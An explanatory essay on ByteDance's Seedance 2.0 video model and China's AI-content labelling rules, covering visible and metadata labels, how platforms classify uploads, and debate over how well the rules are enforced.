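# Seedance 2.0 and China's rules on labelling AI-generated content

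## The launch of Seedance 2.0 and the February 2026 crackdown

Seedance 2.0 is a video-generation model from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company that runs Douyin, China's version of TikTok. A user describes a scene in words, adds pictures or recordings for the model to follow, and receives a short clip with sound. ByteDance officially launched the model on 12 February 2026, when Chinese law had required labels on AI-generated content for five months. On the same day, the national internet regulator announced that it had removed more than half a million pieces of illicit content in a crackdown on unlabelled AI material. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*, an essay from that week, described the two events as hard to reconcile, because one of the attractions of Seedance 2.0 was supposedly that users could download its videos without a watermark.

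### The model and the services that offered it

Seedance 2.0 lets users combine written instructions with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, according to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). For example, a user might supply a photograph for the composition, a clip for the camera movement and a recording for the rhythm. The model can also work from a storyboard. It generates picture and stereo sound together, in videos of up to 15 seconds that may contain several shots. Users can also ask it to replace a character in an existing clip or continue the scene. ByteDance's later technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), gives a minimum length of four seconds and a native resolution of 480p or 720p.

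Viewers did not seem to mind the modest resolution. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous clips and vote for the better one, Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video ranking on 8 April 2026 with a score of 1450, against 1371 for the runner-up, a 1080p version of Google's Veo 3.1. Seedance 2.0 was also cheap to use. Asia Society's *China 5* mentions a user who made a two-minute science-fiction film for 330.6 yuan, or about 45 US dollars. On 31 July, ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) introduced a newer model, Seedance 2.5, which makes 30-second clips.

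Labels matter most on clips that viewers would otherwise take for real, and Seedance 2.0 made such clips easy to produce. PetaPixel's *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* (2026) reports that a programmer in Guangdong province found it very hard to tell whether a video was AI-generated.

In China, the public could use Seedance 2.0 in Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, and in Jimeng, its image and video generator. KrASIA's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.0* also listed Model Ark, a platform from ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, that lets other companies build on ByteDance's models. English-language reports often call Jimeng "Dreamina", Jianying (ByteDance's Chinese video editor) "CapCut", and Maoxiang (an app in which users talk to AI characters) "Catbox". TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026), which covers the regulator's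 later action against these three apps, uses the English names.

CapCut is also the name of the editor that ByteDance offers outside China, which received Seedance 2.0 later. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the model's release to paying CapCut users in Southeast Asia, Latin America, Japan, the United States and elsewhere. A reader who sees a claim about "CapCut" therefore has to check which country's version the writer meant.

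### From a limited test to the official launch

ByteDance released the model in two steps, starting with a limited test on the weekend of 7 and 8 February. Trivium China's *ByteDance's seedance 2.0 sets a new bar in AI video* (2026) described a quiet rollout to a limited group of users, whom PetaPixel identified as selected users of Jimeng. Their clips spread quickly on Chinese and foreign social media, and so did complaints. According to Asia Society, the model had reproduced a person's voice from a photograph alone, and on 10 February the Seedance team suspended the function that let users supply images or videos of real people as reference material.

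On the morning of 12 February, *Seedance 2.0 signals big shift in AI sector* (Cheng, 2026) still described the model as being in limited testing. ByteDance officially launched it later that day. The company aimed the model at professional work in film, e-commerce and advertising, according to *ByteDance Launches Seedance 2.0 AI Video Model to Rival OpenAI, Google* (Jungco, 2026). These users have practical reasons to want unmarked footage, since an advertiser will rarely want another company's logo in a commercial.

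At launch, what users could do with Seedance 2.0 depended partly on which service they used. In *字节发布Seedance 2.0,豆包、即梦官宣接入*, an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, 心月 (2026) reported that the Doubao and Jimeng phone apps let people appear in their own videos after recording themselves to prove their identity. Doubao's desktop and web versions and Jimeng's website did not accept real faces. Labels can also vary by service, because the service that delivers a file can add a notice to the picture or data to the file. A download from Jimeng's website may therefore carry different marks from one from Volcano Engine, so a claim that "Seedance videos" have no watermark needs to specify the service they came from.

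Hollywood studios soon accused ByteDance of copyright infringement, but the complaints on Chinese social media were more about impersonation and trust. On 13 February the social media platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said it would restrict the reach of AI-generated posts that users had not labelled. *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Dou, 2026) connected this decision directly to realistic Seedance 2.0 clips of public figures. People were therefore seeing Seedance videos without a clear notice within a week of the first test, whatever ByteDance's services attached to the files.

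### The regulator's two announcements

Lunar New Year fell on 17 February. Asia Society explains that Chinese technology firms compete especially hard for users around the holiday, when hundreds of millions of people spend long hours on their phones. The holiday audience also draws the attention of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees online content and writes many of the rules that internet companies must follow. It shares its staff with a Communist Party body, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The two are in practice one institution, and news reports use either name. The CAC's authority over AI-generated media rests partly on the Deep Synthesis Provisions, departmental rules in force since January 2023. Article 3 of these provisions, the CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022),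 puts the agency in charge of coordinating supervision across the country, while the telecommunications and police authorities act within their own fields. In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, the head of the CAC's technology bureau says the agency also "actively encourages innovation in AI" while it develops the law.

On 12 February the CAC made two announcements. One was that the authorities had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 pieces of illegal or non-compliant content, as TechNode reported. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called this the first major enforcement action the regulator had disclosed since labels became mandatory. The other announcement opened a month-long holiday campaign. Jiang (2026), in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*,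 lists its targets, which included low-quality, mass-produced AI content, rumours about holiday travel and the impersonation of public figures. AI was only one of several concerns, and The Star's *China cracks down on anti-marriage social media content during Lunar New Year* (2026) led with the campaign against posts that stir up fear of marriage and childbearing.

ChinaTalk treats the removals as the pre-holiday crackdown itself. The difference matters somewhat for Seedance 2.0, because removals the CAC had counted by 12 February can have had little to do with a model that only a small group had been able to use since 7 February. The example cases the CAC published with its figures involved people who posted deceptive videos or sold ways of removing labels, and none involved a company that runs a video generator. The closeness of the dates does not show that the regulator publicly punished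 others for what it tolerated from ByteDance.

### A puzzle that depends on the word "watermark"

ChinaTalk's complaint is broader than the coincidence. The essay argues that China has some of the most ambitious labelling rules in the world. Yet it lists "watermark-free downloads" among the features that were winning Seedance 2.0 attention, and names ByteDance as a company that explicitly promotes watermark-free videos. If the authorities made the rules for a moment like this one, the essay asks, "why does it feel like they're not working?" ByteDance's launch post does not mention watermarks, so it is unclear who promised watermark-free downloads and what exactly the promise covered.

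A "watermark" can be any of four things, and the answer to ChinaTalk's question changes with each.

The most familiar kind of mark is a brand watermark, such as a product's logo in the corner of the frame. It advertises the service, and video companies commonly remove it for paying customers. A logo does not in itself show that a video is AI-generated, and Chinese law does not require one. If promoters of Seedance 2.0 were offering videos without a logo, this did not conflict with the labelling rules, provided the videos still carried the required labels.

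Others use the word for a visible label, meaning a notice that a person can see or hear, such as "AI生成" ("AI-generated"). The official term is "explicit label". In this sense, the conflict looks real. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other government bodies issued the Labelling Measures, titled *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in one English translation, in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. Under the Measures, a service that lets users download or export generated content should ensure that the files contain an explicit label. A Chinese service that advertised downloads without one would need to rely on an exception.

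An embedded label, officially called an "implicit label", is harder to check than a visible one because it is stored in the file's data, chiefly in a metadata field named AIGC. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) explains that visible labels inform audiences, while the metadata helps the authorities trace who is responsible. Viewers cannot tell by watching whether a video without a visible label carries this metadata. An advertisement for watermark-free video probably does not refer to metadata, because few customers would know that it was there.

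Engineers often use "watermark" to mean a digital watermark, a hidden signal in the picture or sound itself. The signal is part of the content, so deleting a metadata field does not remove it. The Chinese rules encourage digital watermarks but do not require them. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025) describes two main types of label under the rules, explicit and implicit. A digital watermark counts as an implicit label, as does the compulsory metadata. A logo alone is neither type, but a service could combine its name and the words "AI-generated" in a single mark that serves as both logo and label.

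People on all sides use the word "watermark" loosely. ChinaTalk writes that China requires AI video to be "labeled, watermarked, and traceable", and a few lines later that Google and Sora, OpenAI's video generator, watermark their output voluntarily. Google's system, SynthID, is a hidden signal, whereas OpenAI put a visible logo on Sora's clips. The ambiguity exists in Chinese too. In the CAC's February notice, as summarised in the law firm 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), one case of removing AI labels involved Xiaohongshu accounts that advertised a "magic tool" for removing watermarks (水印) from Doubao pictures. So "watermark-free" may not refer only to a logo, at least for ByteDance's products. The phrase's meaning in the promotion of Seedance 2.0 remains unclear, because the "magic tool" was sold as a way around ByteDance's marks, and ByteDance itself may have been offering something quite different.

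Under Article 2, the Deep Synthesis Provisions apply only to services within China, so an unlabelled file from CapCut in Brazil would be weak evidence about compliance with Chinese rules. The most troubling case for the regulator would be a ByteDance service in China that gave ordinary users files with neither a visible nor an embedded label.

There are three ways to interpret the episode. According to ChinaTalk, the authorities enforce the rules poorly, partly because they want the AI video industry to grow, and ByteDance could promote watermark-free videos without much fear of the consequences. Alternatively, the rules may permit watermark-free downloads, either because only a logo is missing or because a service is allowed in some circumstances to give a user a file without a visible label. The interpretation most favourable to the CAC is that enforcement works and happens in stages, with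 deceptive posts removed early and action against the companies that generate the videos coming later.

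## What China's labelling rules require

Suppose a user in Shanghai asks Jimeng for a 15-second clip of a flooded metro station, downloads the file and posts it on Weibo. Chinese law gives labelling duties to the app store that offered Jimeng, the company behind Jimeng, the user and Weibo. If all four comply, the clip will have a notice in its opening frames, a record of its origin embedded in the file and another notice beside the video on Weibo.

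The labelling duties come from three documents, each more detailed than the last. The Deep Synthesis Provisions set the basic duty to label. The Labelling Measures divide that duty among the companies and people who handle AI content. The Labelling Standard, officially GB 45438-2025 or *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), sets the wording and size of the labels and the format of the data. Practice guides add technical instructions for particular file types.

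The technical standard for labelling is mandatory. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that "GB" marks a mandatory national standard and "GB/T" a recommended one. It says that mandatory standards have nearly the same authority as laws and regulations, and that compliance staff may find them more useful in practice. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an analysis from the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), notes that the Measures and the Standard implement the older Deep Synthesis Provisions without replacing them.

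### The basic duties in Articles 16 and 17

Article 16 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires services to use technical means to label everything that people generate or edit with them. The label must not interfere with use, and the services must keep logs.

Article 17 requires a conspicuous label, in a reasonable place, where the result might confuse or mislead the public. It lists text that imitates a human writer, synthetic voices, generated or altered faces and poses, and realistic immersive scenes. The list also covers other services that generate content or significantly change it. Services outside the list only have to let users add a conspicuous label and tell them they can.

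The 2025 rules base the embedded label on Article 16 and the visible label on Article 17, so every clip needs an embedded label, but only clips that may confuse people need a visible one. OCPL points out that the rules do not clearly define what counts as confusing. The flooded station is an easy case because viewers could take it for news footage, but a singing cartoon teapot is harder to classify. An appendix to the Labelling Standard lists text-to-video and image-to-video among the typical services that need visible labels, but the appendix is informative rather than binding, and it still requires that the content may confuse people. ByteDance could perhaps argue that the teapot needs no visible label, but a service that produces clips automatically would struggle to judge each one, so labelling them all is safer.

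In its published answers on the Measures, the CAC said that where the state has separate labelling rules for particular activities, those rules apply, and it mentioned news publishing, film and television production, and literary and artistic creation. This is relevant to Seedance 2.0 because ByteDance aims the model at film-makers, but the CAC's answer does not exempt film as such.

### The check at the app store

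Labelling checks begin when an app store reviews a new app. Under Article 7 of the Labelling Measures, the store must ask the developer whether the app offers AI generation and, if it does, check the developer's materials on labelling. Article 13 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions already required app stores to verify that such apps have completed their security assessment and official filing. Stores must refuse, warn, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

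Article 7 requires the app store to check paperwork. The store does not have to generate a test clip and look for the label, and a developer could change its labels after the review. People who use Jimeng through its website do not go through the app store.

Article 12 of the Measures requires a generation service to submit its labelling materials to the authorities when it files its algorithm or undergoes a security assessment. Article 8 also requires the service to describe its labels in the user agreement. A regulator or a user can therefore compare a downloaded clip with what the company said about its labels.

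### The visible label

Article 4 of the Labelling Measures requires Jimeng to place a conspicuous notice on the video's opening frame and another around the area where the video plays. Both are compulsory because the Chinese text joins the two places with 和, "and", but a slip in the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) obscures how they relate. The requirement is stricter than the one for text or audio, where a service may put the notice on the surrounding screen instead of in the content.

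Article 4 also requires downloaded files to carry a visible label. A notice beside Jimeng's player is not part of the saved clip, so only a label in the picture can meet this requirement. Article 9 makes an exception, subject to conditions, for users who ask for a file without a visible label.

The Labelling Standard specifies what makes a video label "conspicuous". The label must be text containing either "人工智能" ("artificial intelligence") or "AI", together with "生成" ("generated"), "合成" ("synthesised") or both. It must appear in legible type at an edge or corner of the opening frames and stay there for at least two seconds at normal playback speed. The height of the characters must be at least 5% of the shorter side of the picture. The service may also repeat the label in the middle or at the end of the video.

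Suppose that the metro clip is 720 pixels wide and 1280 pixels high, the upright shape of a phone screen. The shorter side is 720 pixels, and the calculation is

0.05 × 720 = 36 pixels.

The characters must therefore be at least 36 pixels high. The minimum is the same for a horizontal clip of 1280 by 720, because its shorter side is also 720 pixels. For a clip whose shorter side is 480 pixels, the lower of Seedance 2.0's native resolutions, the minimum is 24 pixels.

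The label can be small and brief. The short form "AI生成", set 36 pixels high, would be roughly 110 pixels wide and cover less than half a percent of the picture. The Standard's own example places the longer "人工智能生成合成" in the lower right corner, which would be about 290 pixels wide at the same height. Jimeng could show either label for only the first two seconds of a 15-second video. A viewer who started watching after that would see no label in the picture, although the notice around the player should still be there.

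A logo can count as a visible label only if it also meets the wording requirement. Jimeng's Chinese name is 即梦AI. A corner logo with only that name would contain "AI" but neither "generated" nor "synthesised", so it would not meet the Standard at any size. "即梦AI生成" adds "generated" (生成) and would qualify if its size, position and duration were right. To judge whether a clip complies, one has to read the logo's words and know when they appeared in the video, so a screenshot is not enough.

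For text and for notices on a screen, the Standard requires both the typeface and the colour to be legible, but for video it mentions only the typeface. A video notice in pale grey letters over a pale sky would probably still break the rules, because Article 4 of the Measures requires the notice to be conspicuous.

Seedance 2.0 also generates sound. For audio content, the Standard allows the label to be a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short). The clause on video requires only a written label, so a clip's soundtrack does not seem to need a separate one while it remains part of the video.

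### The embedded label

Jimeng must also write an embedded label into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored in the file alongside the picture and sound. Article 5 of the Measures requires this label to record that the content is AI-generated, the name or code of the service, and a number for the piece of content. The Standard prescribes a string of text with seven fields, in a metadata field whose name includes "AIGC". For the metro clip, the string could look like this (the company code and clip number are invented, and the line breaks are only for readability):

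```
{"AIGC":{
"Label":"1",
"ContentProducer":"001191110000MA0EXAMPLE10001",
"ProduceID":"CLIP-000042",
"ReservedCode1":"",
"ContentPropagator":"001191110000MA0EXAMPLE10001",
"PropagateID":"CLIP-000042",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

| Field | What it holds | In the specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if a platform suspects that it is | The clip is AI-generated |
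| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generation service | The invented code for Jimeng |
| ProduceID | The generation service's unique number for the content | Jimeng's number for this clip |
| ReservedCode1 | Space for the generation service's security data | Empty |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the distribution platform | Jimeng again, because no platform has handled the clip |
| PropagateID | The distribution platform's unique number for the content | Jimeng's number again |
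| ReservedCode2 | Space for the distribution platform's security data | Empty |

A service may enter either its plain name or an official code in ContentProducer. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted the coding rules in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules* (2025). Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, a technical manual for business customers, explains an example code. It starts with "00", the version of the coding rules. The next "1" stands for an organisation rather than an individual, and the "1" after it means that the organisation's official registration code follows. That code has 18 characters, in this case "91110000MA0EXAMPLE". Another "1" marks a generation service (a distribution platform would have "2"). The final "0001" is the number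 of the particular service or model, so a company with several generators can give each its own code.

The string does not name the person who made the clip, so an investigator would have to go through the company. ContentProducer identifies the service, which can look up ProduceID in the logs it must keep under Article 16 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Article 9 also requires services to verify their users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or an identity document. If the string is intact and the company has kept proper records, the authorities can trace an anonymous clip to a named person in a few steps.

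Apart from its reserved fields, the string is ordinary text that anyone with a metadata editor can rewrite. The reserved fields can be used to detect such changes. In an example in the Standard, the service runs the metadata through a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, and stores the result in ReservedCode1. If someone later changed the metadata, it would no longer match the fingerprint. But services may leave the reserved fields unused, as in the specimen. The Standard also allows only one such string per file, so a platform has to update the existing label instead of adding another.

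TC260 adopted its guide to where the string goes in a video file's metadata on 28 August 2025, four days before the rules took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content* (2025). Companies could have worked from the draft that TC260 had opened for comment in June. The guide covers MP4, MOV and four other video formats, and offers a general method for the rest. Its examples use ffmpeg and exiftool, two widely available programs. Anyone who has downloaded a Seedance 2.0 clip can use such a program to look for the AIGC field. Finding it is much better evidence of an embedded label than anything on the screen.

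### The user's declaration

When the user posts the clip on Weibo, Article 10 of the Labelling Measures requires them to declare that it is AI-generated, using the platform's labelling function. They must do this even if Jimeng has already labelled the file correctly. Platforms must provide the function and remind users to declare AI content. Several platforms, including Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, announced tools for these "author declarations" around the time the rules took effect, according to *以内容标识化解治理困境* by Li Qiangzhi (2025) of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute.

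When Seedance 2.0 launched, users could still ignore the reminder and publish. The regulator tightened the rules for short videos in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026), platforms must now make uploaders choose a label before publishing a short video. The options include "AI-generated content", "fictional or dramatized content", "marketing information", "reposted content" and "personal opinions". Uploaders who have filmed real events may choose "no label required", which viewers do not see. China Daily's *短视频内容标注 content labeling for short videos* (2026) adds that the regulator drew on a trial with 12 platforms, and that platforms must also work through older videos in batches to add missing labels and correct wrong ones.

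The new step makes it harder to forget a declaration, but a dishonest user can still pick the wrong option. The categories also overlap. An AI-generated soap opera is both fictional and AI-generated, so a user could truthfully choose only "fictional" and omit the AI declaration that Article 10 requires.

Article 10 also forbids maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools or services that help others do so. The ban on tools would cover the "magic tool" for Doubao pictures in the CAC's February cases, at least if it removed a required label and not just a logo.

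The word "maliciously" in the Measures leaves it unclear whether ordinary editing is covered. If the Shanghai user trims the first two seconds of the metro clip because nothing happens in them, and so removes the visible label, the user could argue that there was no malice. Article 18 of the older Deep Synthesis Provisions is stricter, since it bans using technical means to delete, alter or hide labels and does not mention malice. However, it does not cover supplying tools for this, which the Measures added. Whatever the motive for the edit, the user must still declare on Weibo that the clip is AI-generated.

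### How the platform sorts the upload

Article 6 of the Measures sets out the checks Weibo must make to decide what to tell users about the clip. Weibo checks the metadata first. If the metadata is missing, it relies on the user's declaration, and if there is no declaration either, on any signs of AI generation it has detected. The result determines how firmly Weibo words its notice.

| What the platform finds | Grade | What the notice tells viewers | Value in the Label field |
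|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata that clearly identifies the content as AI-generated | Confirmed | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No embedded label, but the user declares AI content | Possible | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| No embedded label and no declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI generation | Suspected | The platform suspects that the content is AI-generated | 3 |

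If the user uploads Jimeng's file unchanged, Weibo should find the AIGC string and treat the clip as confirmed AI-generated content, even if the user doesn't declare it. Viewers can therefore still get a notice.

If the user first runs the clip through an editing program that discards the metadata, then declares it as AI-generated on Weibo, it counts as possible AI content. This is slightly odd, because the person who made a video normally knows how they made it, yet an honest declaration leads to a weaker notice than editable metadata does. The rule may exist because a platform cannot verify what users tell it. As a result, a "may be AI-generated" notice on a Chinese platform does not necessarily mean there is any real doubt about the video.

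If the user doesn't declare the clip as AI-generated, Weibo may still notice Jimeng's "AI生成" ("AI-generated") label in the corner of the opening frames. The clip then counts only as suspected AI content, despite this label. If the user has also trimmed off those frames, Weibo's systems or staff must recognise the footage as synthetic themselves. If they don't, Article 6 provides for no notice.

The platform's notice goes around the published content rather than in the picture. The Standard requires on-screen notices to be text that stays on display, either near the content or elsewhere on the page. Weibo's notice could therefore matter more to viewers than Jimeng's two-second label, because someone who starts the video halfway through should still see the notice.

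In all three grades, Weibo must also add its name or code and its own number for the clip to the metadata. If the file is unchanged, Jimeng's details stay in ContentProducer and ProduceID, and Weibo replaces the entries in ContentPropagator and PropagateID. If someone later downloads the clip from Weibo and posts it on Bilibili, Bilibili's details replace Weibo's. Investigators can therefore tell from the file where the clip was generated and where it was last posted, but not where it was posted in between. In a February 2026 article translated by Geopolitechs, Yu Yonghe, the head of the CAC's technology bureau, explained that recording every platform would make content easier to trace but would cost more to transmit, store and process, so the authorities asked for only the last one. If an editing program has wiped the metadata, Weibo can write a new string but has no source for Jimeng's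 number.

Article 6 also leaves a small gap when a clip moves between platforms. If Weibo marks a declared clip with the value 2, for possible AI content, and another user uploads it to Bilibili, the file carries an embedded label that does not clearly identify it as AI-generated. The clip therefore fits none of the three descriptions exactly. The sensible solution would be for Bilibili to repeat Weibo's notice, but the article does not say so explicitly.

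The sources disagree on whether platforms must actively look for AI content. OCPL writes that platforms "must actively detect" it. Yu, in the article that Geopolitechs translated, states that the system does not make detection mandatory, in view of what platforms can recognise. The text of the Measures fits Yu's account better. The Measures require platforms to check the metadata. For suspected content, they specify what platforms must do after detecting traces of AI generation, but set no minimum effort or acceptable error rate. OCPL itself names the lack of a measurable detection standard as a weakness of the system. An unlabelled AI video on Weibo therefore does not by itself prove that Weibo has broken Article 6. The breach would be clearer if the file still contained a valid AIGC string and Weibo had ignored it.

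### Why digital watermarks stayed optional

A digital watermark might have closed some of these gaps, because it remains when the metadata is removed. But Article 5 of the Measures only encourages services to add one, and the Standard sets no technical requirements for watermarks.

The CAC said in the answers it published with the Measures that it had not made digital watermarks compulsory in multimedia files because they were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. It had looked instead for methods that companies could adopt cheaply, such as the metadata field and the Morse rhythm for audio. In the article translated by Geopolitechs, Yu later acknowledged that the industry widely regards watermarking as robust, but argued that it demands more technical skill than many small and medium-sized websites have. The reserved fields in the metadata were meant as a compromise,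 so that companies with more expertise could protect their labels better.

Alibaba Cloud's manual describes a watermarking tool that hides a number of 32 bits by default and 64 bits at most. Sixty-four bits are enough for eight ordinary characters, but the official code for a generation service has 27, so the watermark could not hold the AIGC string. It could hold only a reference number, and a platform would need access to a database to look it up. The platform would also need the right software to find the watermark, while any program that reads metadata can find the AIGC field. For images, a stronger setting makes the watermark more robust but the picture worse, according to the manual.

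These are good reasons not to require watermarks from every small website, but they are less convincing for ByteDance, which has the engineers to build a watermark for Jimeng and could check for it on Douyin, which it also runs. The CAC could have required watermarks only from the largest generation services and let smaller ones rely on metadata. The manual also suggests that the technical barrier is now lower, since a company can buy watermarking from a cloud provider instead of developing it.

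Yu said the authorities would continue to improve techniques including digital watermarking, the identification of AI content, and ways for platforms to recognise one another's embedded labels.

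## The argument that the rules are not enforced

In February 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China, technology and US policy, reported "an abundance of AI-generated videos with no labels at all" on Chinese social media, despite the labelling rules. It argued that this is partly a choice by the Chinese authorities, who are very good at keeping some material offline, including political dissent and irreverent videos of Mao Zedong. In ChinaTalk's view, they seem to tolerate unlabelled AI video because it helps a growing industry and sometimes serves the state's other interests.

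### What people found in their feeds

ChinaTalk describes AI-generated clips of ancient towns, subtly distorted versions of real places in China, and landscapes believable enough to fool an untrained eye. The writer's mother sometimes sends such clips and asks, "Have you been here?" On Xiaohongshu, the writer also found clips of a real hill or building under clouds that moved in an obviously artificial way.

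Irene Zhang had reached a similar view two months earlier. In ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025), she called the labelling requirements a "nothingburger" and their enforcement "uneven at best". Companies had rushed to comply in September 2025, she wrote, but the momentum then faded. She saw unlabelled AI content on Xiaohongshu and WeChat almost every day. One example was a video from a Xiaohongshu user called "Mimi Loves AI", whose name was the only sign that the video was AI-generated. Zilan Qian, who wrote the OCPL analysis, still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Xiaohongshu and WeChat's video channels in early June 2026, after the CAC had started another campaign.

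These observations span six months, so they reflect more than a brief lapse. But they come from a small group of connected sources, since ChinaTalk has also published Qian's work.

None of the three measured how many AI videos lack labels. If 90% of AI videos were labelled, someone who watched 20 of them a day would still see two without labels. Zhang's experience is therefore consistent with either very poor or fairly good compliance. Browsing can also exaggerate the problem, because recommendation algorithms tend to show more AI video to people who keep watching it, or understate it, because viewers miss the most convincing fakes.

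ChinaTalk also describes the rules as stricter than they are. It says videos must have clear labels "at both the beginning and end of the clip", but the closing label is optional. The mistake barely affects ChinaTalk's main examples, which had no labels anywhere and looked real enough to confuse people.

ChinaTalk also observes that ByteDance explicitly promoted watermark-free videos. This is harder to use as evidence, because "watermark-free" may have meant only that the videos had no logo. If ByteDance was openly advertising videos without a compulsory label, it presumably did not expect to be punished.

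### Competition between platforms

ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese platforms compete so fiercely that none wants to be the strictest while the others allow more content. It gives no figures, but a platform that drove away the creators of viral AI videos might lose their audiences to a rival. ADM+S Centre's *Behind "AI slop"* (2026) summarises ethnographic research on people in China who make such videos for a living. A typical creator could produce more than 50 videos a week, and some reported earning 2,700 to 7,000 Australian dollars a month. Some formats, such as "pet dance motorcycle" videos, have drawn tens of millions of views.

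If competition is the main cause, platforms should accept a stricter rule more readily when the regulator imposes it on all of them at once. The compulsory choice of label for short videos, introduced in May 2026, offers a rough test. CCTV News's *六类标注必选其一* (2026) describes how a reporter tried to post videos on 12 platforms about a month later. Ten of them, including Douyin, Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu and Weibo, made the uploader choose a label. The online retailer JD.com and Baidu's publishing platform Baijiahao let the reporter publish with one click, although both had taken part in the regulator's trial since March. The big video platforms had all moved together, as the competition theory predicts. (The test could not show whether uploaders chose truthfully.)

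The theory also predicts that no platform will do much more than it must, but Xiaohongshu does not fit this prediction well. According to Qian's analysis for OCPL, Xiaohongshu handled over a million cases of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026, including more than 800,000 AI-run accounts and nearly 150,000 AI-generated fake posts. Qian considers this well beyond what the state demands. She attributes it to commercial interest, because Xiaohongshu's community depends on contact between real people, whereas platforms that rely on high traffic may prefer to tolerate more synthetic content.

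Yet Qian also kept finding unlabelled videos on Xiaohongshu. If a platform with a business reason to be strict still misses many of them, reluctance to enforce the rules cannot be the whole explanation.

### The state's interest in AI video

The government is enthusiastic about AI video. ChinaTalk notes that state media praise AI-generated content for stimulating the economy, and that the Communist Party is betting on it for online shopping and short entertainment. The state also makes AI video. Broadcasters have introduced AI news anchors, and state television has shown *Poems of Timeless Acclaim*, a series that turns classical poems into ink-wash animations. The State Council, China's cabinet, released its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy on 28 August 2025, four days before the labelling rules took effect.

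China's leadership continued to signal support for AI around the launch of Seedance 2.0. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026), a roundup from later in February, mentions that Premier Li Qiang called for the "scaled and commercialized application" of AI. The Global Times, a party-backed newspaper, called Seedance 2.0 a "Sputnik" moment.

A lot of money is at stake. According to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Titans Tussle in AI Video Gold Rush* (2026), about ten Chinese video models came out between January and April 2026, and Kling, the video generator made by Douyin's rival Kuaishou, earned more than a billion yuan in 2025. In KrASIA's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, the head of ByteDance's Volcano Engine unit says Seedance has brought in over half of what the unit has earned in 2026 from selling access to models.

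All this gives officials a motive for leniency, but ChinaTalk cites no example of an official who spared a company for the sake of growth. Growth also may not require leaving out labels. Customers who make advertisements or films often want unlabelled footage, but a two-second notice would do little harm to most entertainment.

Microdramas, which are serial dramas made for phones with episodes of a few minutes, are a good test of this explanation. ChinaTalk names them among the businesses that the state wants to grow. *China strengthens oversight as AI fuels micro-drama boom* (高, 2026) reports that they have more than 800 million viewers in China and brought in over 100 billion yuan (about 15 billion US dollars) in 2025. A government that put growth first would avoid burdening them.

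Regulators did burden microdrama producers. Since 1 September 2026, every episode of an AI-generated microdrama has had to carry a conspicuous notice, according to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). On 1 December the National Radio and Television Administration, the broadcasting regulator, announced that it had removed nearly 500,000 microdramas. It removed about 280,000 for being formulaic and 195,000 for being vulgar, according to Landymore's *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year's Worth of Microdramas* (2026). It removed another 42,000 for using people's faces or voices without permission. More than 90% of the microdramas released in the first eight months of the year were AI-generated.

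So the authorities were willing to hurt a favoured industry, at least by late 2026. But they removed these series for their content, and a state can be strict about vulgarity while caring much less about labels. The broadcasting regulator also has mixed interests. It helped issue the Labelling Measures, and Qian notes that it also hosts annual competitions for AI-generated content.

Policy may also have changed during the year. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes earlier swings, with minimal regulation from 2017 until early 2020, a crackdown until late 2022, and then looser restrictions to revive the economy until early 2025. Given that pattern, leniency in February and a crackdown in December are both believable, so the growth explanation is hard to refute and of limited use for prediction.

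### Customers abroad

Chinese developers also want foreign users. ChinaTalk argues that if China restricts AI video too heavily, its companies will struggle to attract people who expect the creative freedom of foreign products. Caixin Global's *Exclusive Interview with Kuaishou's Koling* (2025) put the overseas share of Kling's customers at 70%. KrASIA's *China's video AI startups are doing what LLM firms haven't* reports that Hailuo, a generator from the Chinese company MiniMax, met resistance to its subscription prices at home but found a much larger audience abroad.

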